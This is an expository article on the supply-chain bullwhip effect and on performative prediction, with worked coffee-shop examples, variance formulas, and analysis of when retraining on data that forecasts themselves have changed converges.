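# Demand Forecasts That Change Demand: The Bullwhip Effect and Performative Prediction

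## How forecasts turn into orders, and orders into data

A demand forecast is an estimate of how much of a product customers will want over a coming period. Shops, wholesalers and factories use these forecasts to decide how much to buy, make and keep in stock, and often what price to charge. Their decisions affect the sales and orders they record, and they use those records to make the next forecast.

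Two fields study parts of this circle. Operations researchers have long studied the bullwhip effect, which is the growth in the variability of orders as they pass from retailer to wholesaler to factory. Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have studied performative prediction, in which using a model changes the distribution of what it predicts. The usual bullwhip model assumes that forecasts don't affect what the final customer buys. People buy the same number of nappies whatever the shop has forecast, and the variability grows in orders further upstream, towards the factory and its suppliers. Work on performative prediction starts from the case where the forecast does change the outcome.

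### One product, week by week

Suppose a shop sells bags of coffee, counts its stock every Sunday night and then places one order with a wholesaler. Customers have bought 100 bags a week for the past four weeks. The shop forecasts weekly demand as its average sales over the last four weeks (a moving average), so its forecast is 100.

How much stock the shop needs depends on the lead time, L, which is the number of periods between placing an order and receiving the goods. Papers count these periods differently, so their formulas can look inconsistent. Here L is counted as in *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, where an order placed at the end of period t arrives at the start of period t + L. If the coffee ordered on Sunday night comes the next morning, L = 1. If it comes on the Monday eight days after the order, L = 2. Whatever the shop has in stock and on order on Sunday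 night must last for L periods of demand, because the following Sunday's order arrives only after those periods. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, place the order at the beginning of a period and write v for the delay, so the stock must last v + 1 periods. Their v + 1 equals L, so their results for a lead time of zero hold for L = 1.

The shop gets from forecast to order by the order-up-to rule: each period, order enough to bring stock plus goods on order, less backorders (units that customers have asked for and not yet received), up to a target set from the forecast. In the version of Chen and colleagues,

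target = L × (forecast demand per period) + z × σ

where σ is the estimated standard deviation of the forecast error over L periods, and z is a number the firm picks according to how rarely it wants to run out. The product z × σ is the safety stock. Since last week's order already brought the shop up to the old target, this week's order comes to

order = last period's demand + (new target − old target).

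Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, cite a 1958 result by Karlin and Scarf that the rule minimises the combined cost of holding stock and of backorders if ordering and capacity cost nothing extra.

Now suppose the shop holds its safety stock at 40 bags, so its target is 2 × 100 + 40 = 240. Customers buy 120 bags in week 5, then go back to 100.

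| Week | Sales | Four-week average | Target | Order on Sunday night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 240 | 100 |
| 5 | 120 | 105 | 250 | 130 |
| 6 | 100 | 105 | 250 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 105 | 250 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 105 | 250 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 240 | 90 |

In week 5 the shop orders 130 bags, 120 to replace what it sold and ten more because its forecast for the next two weeks has gone up by five bags a week. In week 9 the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls back, and the shop orders 90 bags although customers are still buying 100.

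The bullwhip ratio is the variance of the orders a firm places divided by the variance of the demand it receives, and a ratio above 1 means amplification. Over weeks 5 to 9 the shop sells and orders the same total, 520 bags, but the variance of its orders is about 2.9 times the variance of its sales. Real ratios can be much higher. Stephen Disney, who wrote the entry on the bullwhip effect for Petropoulos and colleagues, describes a UK dairy product whose production orders had 7.68 times the variance of the weekly demand from a grocery retailer.

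The wholesaler doesn't see how the shop calculated its order. It sees only an order for 130 bags, and in many supply chains such orders are a wholesaler's only information about demand. If it follows the same rule with the same lead time and four-week average, it orders 145 bags from the factory. Customers account for 20 of the 45 extra bags, the shop's forecast for 10, and the wholesaler's forecast for 15.

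The shop's orders also affect its data. At the start of week 5 it had 140 bags on the shelf and another 100 on the way. If 160 people had wanted a bag that week, the till would have recorded 140 sales, and the shop would have had no record of the other 20 customers unless they left their names and waited. Demand that goes unrecorded because an item is out of stock is called censored demand. The next four-week average would then have been 110 instead of 115, and the shop would have ordered fewer bags.

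### How the bullwhip effect became a subject

Petropoulos and colleagues trace economists' discussion of the effect back to Mitchell in 1924. The effect interested economists partly because studies of national data in the 1980s found that production varied more than demand. This was puzzling because inventories are supposed to let a manufacturer produce steadily while sales go up and down.

The simulations came from Jay Forrester, an engineer who had built radar controls and early digital computers before he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's management school in 1956. Managers at General Electric told him they were puzzled that their household appliance factories ran three or four shifts in some years and laid off half their workers a few years later. They suspected the business cycle. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls finding out how the company made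 its hiring and inventory decisions. He then drew up columns for inventories, employees and orders on a notebook page and worked out in pencil, week by week, what the company's policies implied. He found that employment could swing even if incoming orders stayed constant.

Lane and Sterman (2011), in *Jay Wright Forrester*, describe each manager as responding in a locally rational way to the information and incentives he had, trying to serve customers well without piling up stock. During the war, Forrester had built a device that used feedback to hold a ship's radar antenna steady as the ship pitched and rolled. The chain of appliance managers also worked by feedback, but it amplified disturbances. Kleiner's *Jay Forrester’s Shock to the System*, written decades later, reports that in the General Electric case retail sales rose by 10 percent, retailers waiting for deliveries placed further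 orders, and orders at the factory jumped by 51 percent. When the goods had all arrived, the shops had too many, and production eventually fell to 3 percent below where it had started.

The name "bullwhip effect" came from Procter & Gamble. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a magazine article that Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) published in the same year as their technical paper, describes what the company's logistics executives saw in the order patterns for Pampers. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, and retail sales fluctuated only moderately. Distributors' orders varied more than the executives could explain, and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more. Hewlett-Packard executives found the same pattern for a printer. A reseller's sales fluctuated moderately, its orders fluctuated more, and the printer division's orders to the company's integrated circuit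 division fluctuated most. This evidence is thin, because the article reports what executives noticed without giving ratios for either company, and the chart of one shop's sales and orders that opens the technical paper uses real data that the authors altered for confidentiality.

What Lee and colleagues added was an account of why the swings appear even when everyone in the chain is rational. They begin with a retailer for whom nothing goes wrong. It makes no use of past demand to forecast, its supplier can always deliver after a fixed lead time, an order carries no fixed cost, and the purchase price never changes. The best target is then a constant, every order equals the previous period's demand, and the bullwhip ratio is exactly 1. Dropping the conditions one at a time gives the four causes:

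- Demand signal processing: a retailer that takes a good week as a sign of more to come raises its target and orders more than it sold, as the coffee shop did.
- Order batching: a firm for which each order is costly saves up its needs and orders once a month, say, so that its supplier gets a spike followed by nothing.
- Price fluctuation: buyers stock up during a manufacturer's discount and then stop buying until they have run the stock down.
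- Rationing: when a supplier shares out scarce goods in proportion to orders, customers ask for more than they need and cancel later.

The claim about rationality affects the choice of remedy. John Sterman had attributed the swings in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain, to players' misperceptions, especially their tendency to forget goods they had already ordered. If misperceptions are the only cause, training should help. Lee and colleagues accept that they are part of the cause, but expect more from changing the chain itself, above all from letting the factory see what shops actually sell. The amplification that forecasting alone produces can be calculated, and depends largely on the coffee shop's lead time and averaging window.

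In rationing, unlike the other three causes, orders depend on a forecast about supply, and those orders can make the forecast come true. Lee and colleagues report that in the 1980s computer makers several times expected a shortage of memory chips, and orders shot up without a rise in consumption. Buyers placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, took the first delivery and cancelled the rest. Such phantom orders exceed what buyers need and lengthen the queue at the factory. According to Lane and Sterman, customers then respond to longer delivery times by raising their safety stocks and ordering further ahead, which drains suppliers' inventories and slows deliveries further.

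### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is self-fulfilling if making and acting on it pushes the outcome towards the forecast, and self-defeating if doing so pushes the outcome away. The feedback coefficient, b, is how much the outcome moves when the forecast moves by one unit. It is positive for self-fulfilling forecasts, negative for self-defeating ones, and zero when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with a forecast of tomorrow's rain.

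Retail forecasts can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. If a shop forecasts sales of 60 winter coats, stocks 60 and sells them all, its forecast looks perfect even if 90 people wanted a coat. Up to 90, each additional coat in the forecast would have meant one more coat sold, so b is 1. If a supermarket expects strawberries to sell slowly, cuts their price on Friday and sells out by Saturday, the price cut has made its forecast wrong.

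It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a forecast has fulfilled itself. Kleiner relates that Forrester, as an adviser to the young Digital Equipment Corporation, told its board that orders result from expansion, whereas most companies think expansion results from orders. The company took over an empty factory floor as big as two football fields and nine months later had filled it with machines and people. The extra space may have brought in the orders, but a fast-growing computer firm might have received them anyway.

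The worry that such effects make social forecasting impossible goes back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his 1928 argument that any economic forecast published with enough authority causes economic activity, which changes the outcome and so invalidates the forecast. Better statistics would not help, because the problem does not lie in the data.

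In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, distinguished private predictions, which nobody else hears, from public ones, which can alter events. They showed that a public prediction can still come true. Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and R(f) is the share she gets if the published forecast is f. On a graph of R, outcome and forecast are equal along the diagonal. The curve cannot lie below the diagonal at f = 0, because no share is less than 0, or above it at f = 1, because no share is more than 1. If R has no jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after everyone has read it.

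This shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more complex model, of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

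The more pressing difficulty for a firm is that it does not work out R. It makes a forecast, acts on it, looks at what happened and forecasts again. Suppose R(f) = 1 − f, a strongly self-defeating case with b = −1. A forecast of 0.5 would come true, but a forecaster who starts at 0.3 and always predicts the last outcome gets 0.7, then 0.3, and keeps alternating between the two. According to Palacio-Vera, Rothschild found something similar in 1964 using the cobweb model of farm prices, in which growers decide how much to produce before they know the price. With perfect public forecasts, the price swings shrink until the price settles, provided the market is stable to begin with, but with imperfect forecasts the price never reaches equilibrium.

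Even when forecasts settle, the result isn't guaranteed to be good either. After a season in which it forecast sales of 60 coats and sold 60, the coat shop has no reason to change anything. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such resting points to echo chambers, because the data that the model helps to produce give no evidence against it, though another model might do better.

The coffee shop's orders return to 100 five weeks after the busy week, the forecaster facing 1 − f never settles, and the coat shop settles immediately on a number a third too low. All three learn from the results of their own decisions, using methods that seem reasonable to whoever uses them. When does such a forecaster settle, when does it oscillate, and when does it settle on a bad number?

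## Why forecasting makes orders swing more than sales

The coffee shop's rule is simple enough that we can calculate its long-run effect on orders exactly. Chen and colleagues did this for a retailer and a manufacturer in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000). They assumed an order-up-to rule and a forecast that averages demand over the last p periods. In the simplest case, each period's demand is also independent of every other's, so a busy week doesn't help predict the next one.

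### The derivation

At the end of each period, the latest demand enters the average and the demand from p periods earlier drops out. The forecast therefore moves by the difference between these two numbers, divided by p. The target is L times the forecast plus safety stock. If the shop keeps its safety stock fixed, the target moves by L/p times the same difference. Since the order equals the latest demand plus the change in the target,

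order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand p periods earlier.

The two demands are independent and have the same variance. The variance of the order is then the sum of the squared weights times the variance of demand, which gives

bullwhip ratio = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

For a lead time of L = 4 and a five-week average, the weights are 1.8 and −0.8 and the ratio is 3.88. A 20-week average changes the weights to 1.2 and −0.2 and lowers the ratio to 1.48. The coffee shop, with L = 2 and p = 4, has a long-run ratio of 2.5. The earlier figure of 2.9 came from five weeks in which sales averaged 104 bags instead of the usual 100. The ratio depends only on L/p, so a shop whose lead time doubles has to average over twice as many weeks to keep the same ratio.

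The longer the lead time, the more a change in the forecast changes the next order. Suppose a shop with L = 4 raises its forecast from 100 to 101 bags a week. The stock on its shelf and the orders already on their way have to last four weeks, but the shop planned them for sales of 100 a week, so they are now four bags short. The shop can't enlarge orders it has already sent, so it adds all four bags to tonight's order. If the forecast then stays at 101, next week's order only replaces what the shop has sold. The wholesaler sees a one-off jump of four bags, and a matching dip if the shop later lowers its forecast back to 100.

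The formula is exact for a fixed safety stock. Most shops also re-estimate how variable demand is, which changes the safety stock and adds variance to their orders, so Chen and colleagues state the result as a lower bound. For normally distributed demand, Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* raises the bound by z²L/p². With L = 4, p = 5 and z = 2, the bound rises from 3.88 to 4.52. If p is 20 instead, it rises by only 0.04.

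The derivation also allows negative orders, as if the shop could return bags at no cost after a very quiet week. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this made little difference. *The impact of forecasting on the bullwhip effect*, a working paper that rules out negative orders, also confirms the main findings by simulation. Serving many shops doesn't lower the bound for the manufacturer if all the shops have the same lead time and averaging window, because the same bound then applies to their combined orders relative to their combined sales.

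### Reacting to noise, and reacting to news

Average demand in this model never changes, so the retailer has no reason to keep revising its forecast. Boute and Lambrecht, in *Exploring the bullwhip effect by means of spreadsheet simulation*, point out that the best forecast of independent demand is the long-run average. With that forecast, the target never moves and the ratio is 1. All the amplification in the formula comes from revising the forecast in response to random changes in demand. But the retailer doesn't know the long-run average, or whether it is about to change.

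In practice, one week's demand often helps predict the next week's. Suppose that half of any deviation from average demand carries over into the following week. With L = 4, Chen and colleagues' formula for correlated demand then gives a ratio of 3.79 for a five-week average and 1.48 for a 20-week average. Marchena (2010), in *Measuring and implementing the bullwhip effect under a generalized demand process*, gives formulas for a retailer that makes the statistically best forecast. For the same demand and L, they give a ratio of 2.82. The best forecast therefore amplifies swings in demand less than the five-week average does but more than the 20-week average does, so a ratio above 1 does not prove that a firm forecasts badly.

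The contrast is greater when good weeks tend to precede bad ones. If half of each week's deviation from average sales carries over to the next week with the opposite sign, the best forecast gives a ratio of 0.36, so orders are steadier than sales, while the five-week average gives 3.97. Marchena also shows that with the best forecast, a longer lead time doesn't always increase the ratio. The usual advice to shorten lead times is therefore safer for firms that use simple averages than for firms in general. Hsieh, Giloni and Hurvich (2016), in *Impact of Exponential Smoothing on Inventory Costs in Supply Chains*, show that when demand is correlated, exponential smoothing, another simple method, can raise a retailer's expected inventory costs to over ten times what they would be with a better forecast.

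Exponential smoothing is one of the most common forecasting methods in business. The new forecast is a weighted average of the latest demand, with weight λ, and the previous forecast, with weight 1 − λ. The order then equals the latest demand plus Lλ times the gap between that demand and the old forecast. With independent demand, the old forecast has λ/(2 − λ) times the variance of demand, and the ratio comes to

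1 + 2Lλ + 2L²λ²/(2 − λ).

This too is a lower bound if the safety stock varies. *The Impact of Exponential Smoothing Forecasts on the Bullwhip Effect* (2000) gives the full analysis. To compare the two methods fairly, Chen and colleagues set λ = 2/(p + 1), which gives both forecasts the same error variance. For L = 4, the ratio is 5.80 with smoothing and 3.88 with a five-week moving average. With a 20-week average, the ratio is 1.48, compared with 1.91 for the matching smoothed forecast. In the five-week case, smoothing puts a third of the weight on the latest week, while the moving average puts a fifth.

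Estimating a trend in demand makes orders still more variable, even when there is no trend. Chen and colleagues show that the extra variance depends on how the firm updates its estimate of the trend, not on how steep the true trend is.

### Four firms in a row

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, extend the smoothing result to a chain of any length. Each firm in their model sees only the orders of the firm below it. It smooths them with weight λ and multiplies the resulting forecast by θ to get its target. A common choice for θ is the lead time plus one period as they count it, which is the same number as L here. If no firm's θ or λ is below the values in the formula, the variance that customer demand causes in the orders of stage k is at least

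Γᵏ × the variance of customer demand, where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

Γ is the ratio for a single firm, with θ in place of L. For θ = 3 and λ = 0.2 it is 1 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.6. Multiplying this ratio over four stages gives 2.6⁴, or about 46. The exact figure is nearer 50, because the ordering rule amplifies rapid fluctuations more than slow ones, and the orders reaching the second firm already contain more rapid fluctuations than customers' purchases do. Long and colleagues apply the same mathematics to random errors in AI agents' ordering decisions, which also grow as they move upstream.

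A factory manager should not expect to measure a ratio of 46. If customers buy 100 bags a week with a standard deviation of 10, the fourth firm's orders would have a standard deviation of at least 68, and in some weeks it would send goods back. Assuming free returns makes little difference for one shop, but the assumption is hard to believe at the top of a chain like this. The bound is therefore better evidence that amplification compounds than of how large it gets.

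The swings compound because each firm forecasts its customer's orders instead of final demand. Passing the shop's sales figures up the chain helps, but only modestly. In the coffee example, the wholesaler saw only the shop's order for 130 bags, raised its forecast by 7.5 bags a week and ordered 145. If it had seen the shop's sales, it would have raised its forecast by 5 and ordered 140, because it would still have needed to replace the 130 bags the shop ordered and add ten to cover its own lead time.

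According to Chen and colleagues, when firms share sales data, the ratio at any stage is given by the single-firm formula, with L replaced by the total lead time from the shop up to that stage. Without sharing, the ratio is at least the product of the single-firm ratios. The table shows the results for four firms that all have the coffee shop's lead time and averaging window. Its last column comes from applying the shop's two weights, 1.5 and −0.5, again at each stage.

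| Firm placing the order | Sales data shared | Not shared, lower bound | Not shared, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Distributor | 8.5 | 15.6 | 24.1 |
| Factory | 13.0 | 39.1 | 83.1 |

Sharing data cuts the factory's ratio by more than four fifths, but the ratio is still 13 even though all four firms use the same data, forecast and rule. Averaging over 16 weeks instead of four would reduce the ratio more than sharing does, to about 3.1, even if the firms shared nothing.

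### The price of steady orders

Within the model, a longer moving average makes the forecast both steadier and more accurate. When demand is independent from week to week and its average never changes, the error variance of a p-week moving-average forecast is 1 + 1/p times the variance of demand, or 1.2 times for five weeks and 1.05 times for 20.

A longer average adjusts more slowly when demand really changes. Suppose sales at two shops with L = 4 rise permanently from 100 to 120 bags a week. Each shop's target must eventually rise by 80 bags, 20 for each week of lead time. The first shop uses a five-week average, so it orders 136 bags a week for five weeks and then 120. The second uses a 20-week average, so it orders 124 a week for 20 weeks and then 120. Both buy the same 80 extra bags, but four weeks after the change, the first shop's target is still 16 bags too low and the second's is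 64 too low, so the second shop is much more likely to run out. A shop can't tell in the first busy week whether the change will last, so it has to choose an averaging window by guessing how often lasting changes happen.

A firm can also change its ordering rule without changing its forecast. The order-up-to rule closes the whole gap between the target and the stock position every week, while an order-smoothing rule closes only part of it. Suppose the coffee shop keeps a fixed target and orders its usual 100 bags plus half of any further shortfall. After the week in which it sells 120, it orders 110, then 105, then 102.5, and so on. The wholesaler gets a smaller increase spread over several weeks, during which the shop has less stock than it wanted.

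Boute and Lambrecht measure how much stock swings by dividing the variance of net stock (stock on hand less backorders) by the variance of demand. A shop with a higher ratio needs more safety stock to give its customers the same service. *Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains* (Caldentey, Giloni and colleagues, 2026) compares four ordering rules for independent demand and a one-period lead time. All figures in the table are multiples of the variance of demand.

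| Ordering rule | Variance of orders | Supplier's forecast error | Variance of shop's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order exactly what was sold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Order the average of the last six periods' sales | 0.17 | 0.028 | 2.53 |
| Close half the gap each period (exponential smoothing) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Binomial smoothing over six periods | 0.25 | 0.001 | 2.88 |

A shop that uses a moving average of its sales to set its target stock level makes its orders more variable than its sales. It can make its orders much steadier by ordering the average itself, but its stock will then fluctuate more.

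### Is variance the right thing to reduce?

Reducing the variance of orders has little value in itself. *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, a paper in *Operations Research*, models several shops that order one product from a factory with limited capacity, where larger shipments cost less per unit to transport. It compares two widely used types of replenishment strategy and finds that steadier orders at the factory do not necessarily lower the chain's total cost. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who calculated variances, not costs, but it weakens any argument that infers waste from a high bullwhip ratio alone.

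Caldentey and colleagues object to using variance as the measure. A supplier can prepare for a swing that it sees coming, so they judge a rule by how much of the next order the supplier can't predict from earlier ones. Their binomial rule spreads each period's demand over later orders in proportions that rise and then fall. Over six periods these are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1 thirty-seconds. Only one thirty-second of the latest demand appears in the next order. The rest of that order reflects older demand, which the supplier can work out from the orders it has already received. The six-period average is the best rule in the table by variance, but the binomial rule gives the supplier a far smaller forecast error, though it has about 14 percent more variance in the shop's stock. Caldentey and colleagues also prove that no rule can make orders almost perfectly predictable without letting the shop's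 stock swing ever more widely.

Their supplier is unusually capable, with an unlimited record of past orders from which it makes the best possible forecast. Its costs depend only on forecast errors, because it holds stock against surprises and pays for rushed production when the stock runs out. Boute and Lambrecht's spreadsheet also includes a charge for every change in production, and a factory with such costs pays even for swings it has predicted perfectly. Li and Dörfler (2024), in *Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts*, are more concerned with peaks, since warehouses and trucks have fixed capacities. In one of their examples, orders that jump sharply and settle quickly score better on the sum of squared deviations over time than orders with a lower peak that take longer to settle. Li and Dörfler propose measuring the largest deviation that bounded forecast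 errors and demand swings could cause. No single number covers all these costs, and the bullwhip ratio is probably most useful to a supplier that has to pay for adjusting its output.

Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, estimate how much early and late demand signals contribute to the amplification at 4,689 public US companies. Signals that firms observe more than three quarters of a year ahead account for 30 percent of the amplification, and signals they observe less than one quarter ahead account for 51 percent. A firm therefore knows about a good part of the amplification in advance, but its supplier benefits only if the firm shares the information or the supplier can infer it from past orders.

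The difference between variance and surprise also helps with a recent dispute about order batching, one of the four causes that Lee and colleagues identified. Ma and Huo (2025), in *A Critical Note on "Information Distortion in a Supply Chain"*, consider two shops that each sell an average of 10 units a week, with a variance of 1. Both shops order in the same week, once every two weeks. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the combined orders a variance of 402, against 2 for sales, a ratio of 201. Ma and Huo note that studies of real firms typically report single-digit ratios. They argue that the formula counts some demand twice, in overlapping batches, and misdescribes how many shops order in a given week. They conclude that batching need not make orders any more variable than sales.

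The criticism of the formula is unconvincing in this example. The supplier receives about 40 units one week and none the next, and the variance of that weekly series is indeed 402. Ma and Huo get a different answer because they leave out the empty weeks and compare each batch with the next batch. Even so, for independent demand and a long record, their own formula gives a batch covering R weeks R times the variance of one week's demand, which is still amplification by their test. (It is also exactly how much customers' purchases over R weeks vary, so batching adds nothing if one compares totals over the same number of weeks.)

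The ratio of 201 is unusually high because customers in the example buy so steadily. If weekly sales at each shop had a variance of 100 instead of 1, the original formula would give a ratio of 3. If the two shops ordered in alternate weeks, the supplier would receive orders for about 20 units every week and the ratio would be 1. A supplier that knows the shops' ordering schedule can predict almost all of the variance of 402 in their combined orders, because the size of the combined order has a variance of only 4 in the weeks when one arrives. The supplier still has to ship about 40 units one week and none the next.

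## The theory of retraining on data the model has changed

In the ordering models above, customers buy the same amount whatever the shop forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictive models of all kinds whose predictions can change the data. They asked when repeated retraining still converges, and how good the resulting model is.

### Stable and optimal models

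Let θ now stand for a model's parameters, which may be one number or millions. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that result from using the model with those parameters. A loss function scores each prediction, for example by its squared error, and a model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. To find it, a firm would have to evaluate each model on the data that model would bring about. A firm that retrains can't do this, because it only has data from the model it used. It compares all models on those data and picks the best one. If that is the model already in use, the model is performatively stable.

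Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a feature X, which is +1 or −1. The model gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the coin's bias without the forecast's influence, and ε is how strongly the forecast shifts the true probability, so it corresponds to the feedback coefficient b. The best fit to the resulting data has parameter μ + εθ. Retraining changes nothing if this equals θ, so the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

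With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, three models compare as follows.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = +1 | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect (θ = μ) | 0.100 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right. The optimal model overstates the probability of heads but has a smaller error, because its forecasts make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

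In this example the stable model is nearly as good as the optimal one, but the gap can be much wider. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite earlier work in which the stable model sometimes has the highest performative risk of all. This happens with a fair coin that follows forecasts closely. Let μ = 0 and ε = 0.8, with θ between −1/2 and 1/2. Retraining leads to θ = 0, which forecasts 50 percent and has an average squared error of 0.25. Every other allowed model does better. At θ = 1/2 the model is certain of heads whenever X = +1, heads then comes up 90 percent of the time, and the error is 0.10. Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit, proportional to ε, on how far apart stable and optimal models can be, but for this coin every allowed model falls within that limit.

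### When retraining settles

Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point: ε must be less than γ/β. The three quantities are:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters move by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε units. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a firm that forecasts a single number, ε is the size of b without its sign.
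- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. The slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit that the parameters move, so a large γ means a sharply curved loss with a well-marked minimum.
- β, the smoothness of the loss. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β.

The squared error (y − f)² of a forecast f has slope 2(f − y) with respect to f, so γ and β are both 2 and the condition becomes ε < 1.

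Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short version of the proof, which compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If the models are a distance d apart, their data are at most εd apart, so the slopes of the average loss on the two data sets differ by at most βεd. The first loss has zero slope at its minimum, so the slope of the second loss there is at most βεd. Since that slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the second minimum is at most (εβ/γ)d away. These minima are the retrained models, so each retraining multiplies the distance between models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 1/2, ten retrainings bring a model about a thousand times closer to the stable point.

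The forecaster who faced an outcome of 1 − f and never settled has ε = 1, exactly on the threshold. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so no forecast is stable and retraining alternates between 1 and 0. Jumps like this can arise wherever people act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off get extra help, and the graduation rate jumps at the cut-off.

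Even very weak feedback can keep retraining from converging if the loss has no curvature. Suppose the loss is y × θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ, with ε positive. If θ is positive, so is y, and the best model on those data is θ = −1. Then y becomes negative, and the best model is θ = +1. Retraining alternates between −1 and +1 however small ε is.

The theorem covers the worst case, so retraining can succeed even when the condition fails. In the coat shop example, ε is also 1, yet retraining settles immediately. The theorem also assumes the firm sees the whole distribution in each round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be below γ/(2β), and the number of samples required for their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of variables in the data.

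### A fixed signal plus feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, looks at a more specific model that can be solved exactly, including for strong feedback. The average outcome is

s + b × deployed forecast,

where s is a signal that the forecast doesn't affect. His example is the time people spend watching a video. The signal is the quality of the video, and b is positive because the platform gives videos with high forecasts a more prominent place.

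The firm retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the square of the forecast. Such a penalty is a form of regularisation, which machine-learning engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. Setting the slope of this sum to zero gives

new forecast = (s + b × old forecast) / (1 + δ).

The forecast stops changing at s/(1 + δ − b), and each retraining multiplies the distance from that point by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges if the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ. In the table, s is 50, 180 or 220, depending on b, so that a forecast of 100 would come true in every column, and the last column adds a penalty.

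| Retraining | b = 0.5 | b = −0.8 | b = −1.2 | b = −1.2, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 110 | 84 | 76 | 50.7 |
| 2 | 105 | 112.8 | 128.8 | 106.1 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 89.8 | 65.4 | 61.8 |
| 4 | 101.3 | 108.2 | 141.5 | 97.3 |
| 5 | 100.6 | 93.4 | 50.2 | 68.9 |
| Settles at | 100 | 100 | never | 81.5 |

The penalty changes the factor from −1.2 to −0.8, so the swings die down, but the forecast stays wrong. It settles at 81.5, while the outcome is 220 − 1.2 × 81.5, or about 122, and further retraining doesn't close the gap. With δ = 0.3 the forecast settles at 88, which is less biased, but each retraining removes only about 8 percent of the remaining distance. A firm that knows b can correct the settled forecast by multiplying it by (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b). For the forecast of 81.5, the multiplier is 2.7/2.2, which gives 100.

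When forecasts are self-defeating, smaller steps can restore convergence without bias. Hardt proves this for stochastic gradient descent, a method that adjusts the model slightly after each data point. Under some conditions on the data, and with steps that shrink at a suitable rate, the method reaches the stable point for any b below 1 without a penalty. Exponential smoothing has a similar effect. If the firm in the third column gives equal weight to the latest outcome and its old forecast, its forecast goes from 120 to 98, then to 100.2 and 99.98.

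Small steps fail if b is above 1, because every step then leads away from the fixed point. A penalty still makes the forecast settle, but the result is hard to use as a number. With b = 1.5, s = 50 and δ = 1, the forecast settles at 100, which the correction formula turns into −100. Hardt therefore claims only that retraining finds the direction of the signal. Forecasts for different videos end up proportional to the videos' quality, so the ranking is right even if the platform's influence far outweighs quality. Rescaling the forecasts to a fixed overall size after each retraining also recovers this direction, for positive feedback of any strength.

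This ranking depends on b being the same for every item. Hardt's formula for the case where b differs shows that a worse video can rank first. Without a penalty, the forecast for a video with a signal of 12 and b = 0.2 settles at 15, while the forecast for one with a signal of 10 and b = 0.5 settles at 20. The model does allow deployment to change how often each kind of case appears in the data in almost any way, as long as no kind disappears, because the forecaster is flexible enough to fit each kind separately.

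### Measuring the feedback

Two retrainings are enough to reveal b in this model. Each change in the forecast is b/(1 + δ) times the previous change, so

b = (1 + δ) × second change / first change.

In the last column of the table, the forecast falls by 69.3 and then rises by 55.5. The ratio of the second change to the first is −0.8, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives −1.2. The firm can then also work out s and move to 100 without waiting for retraining to converge.

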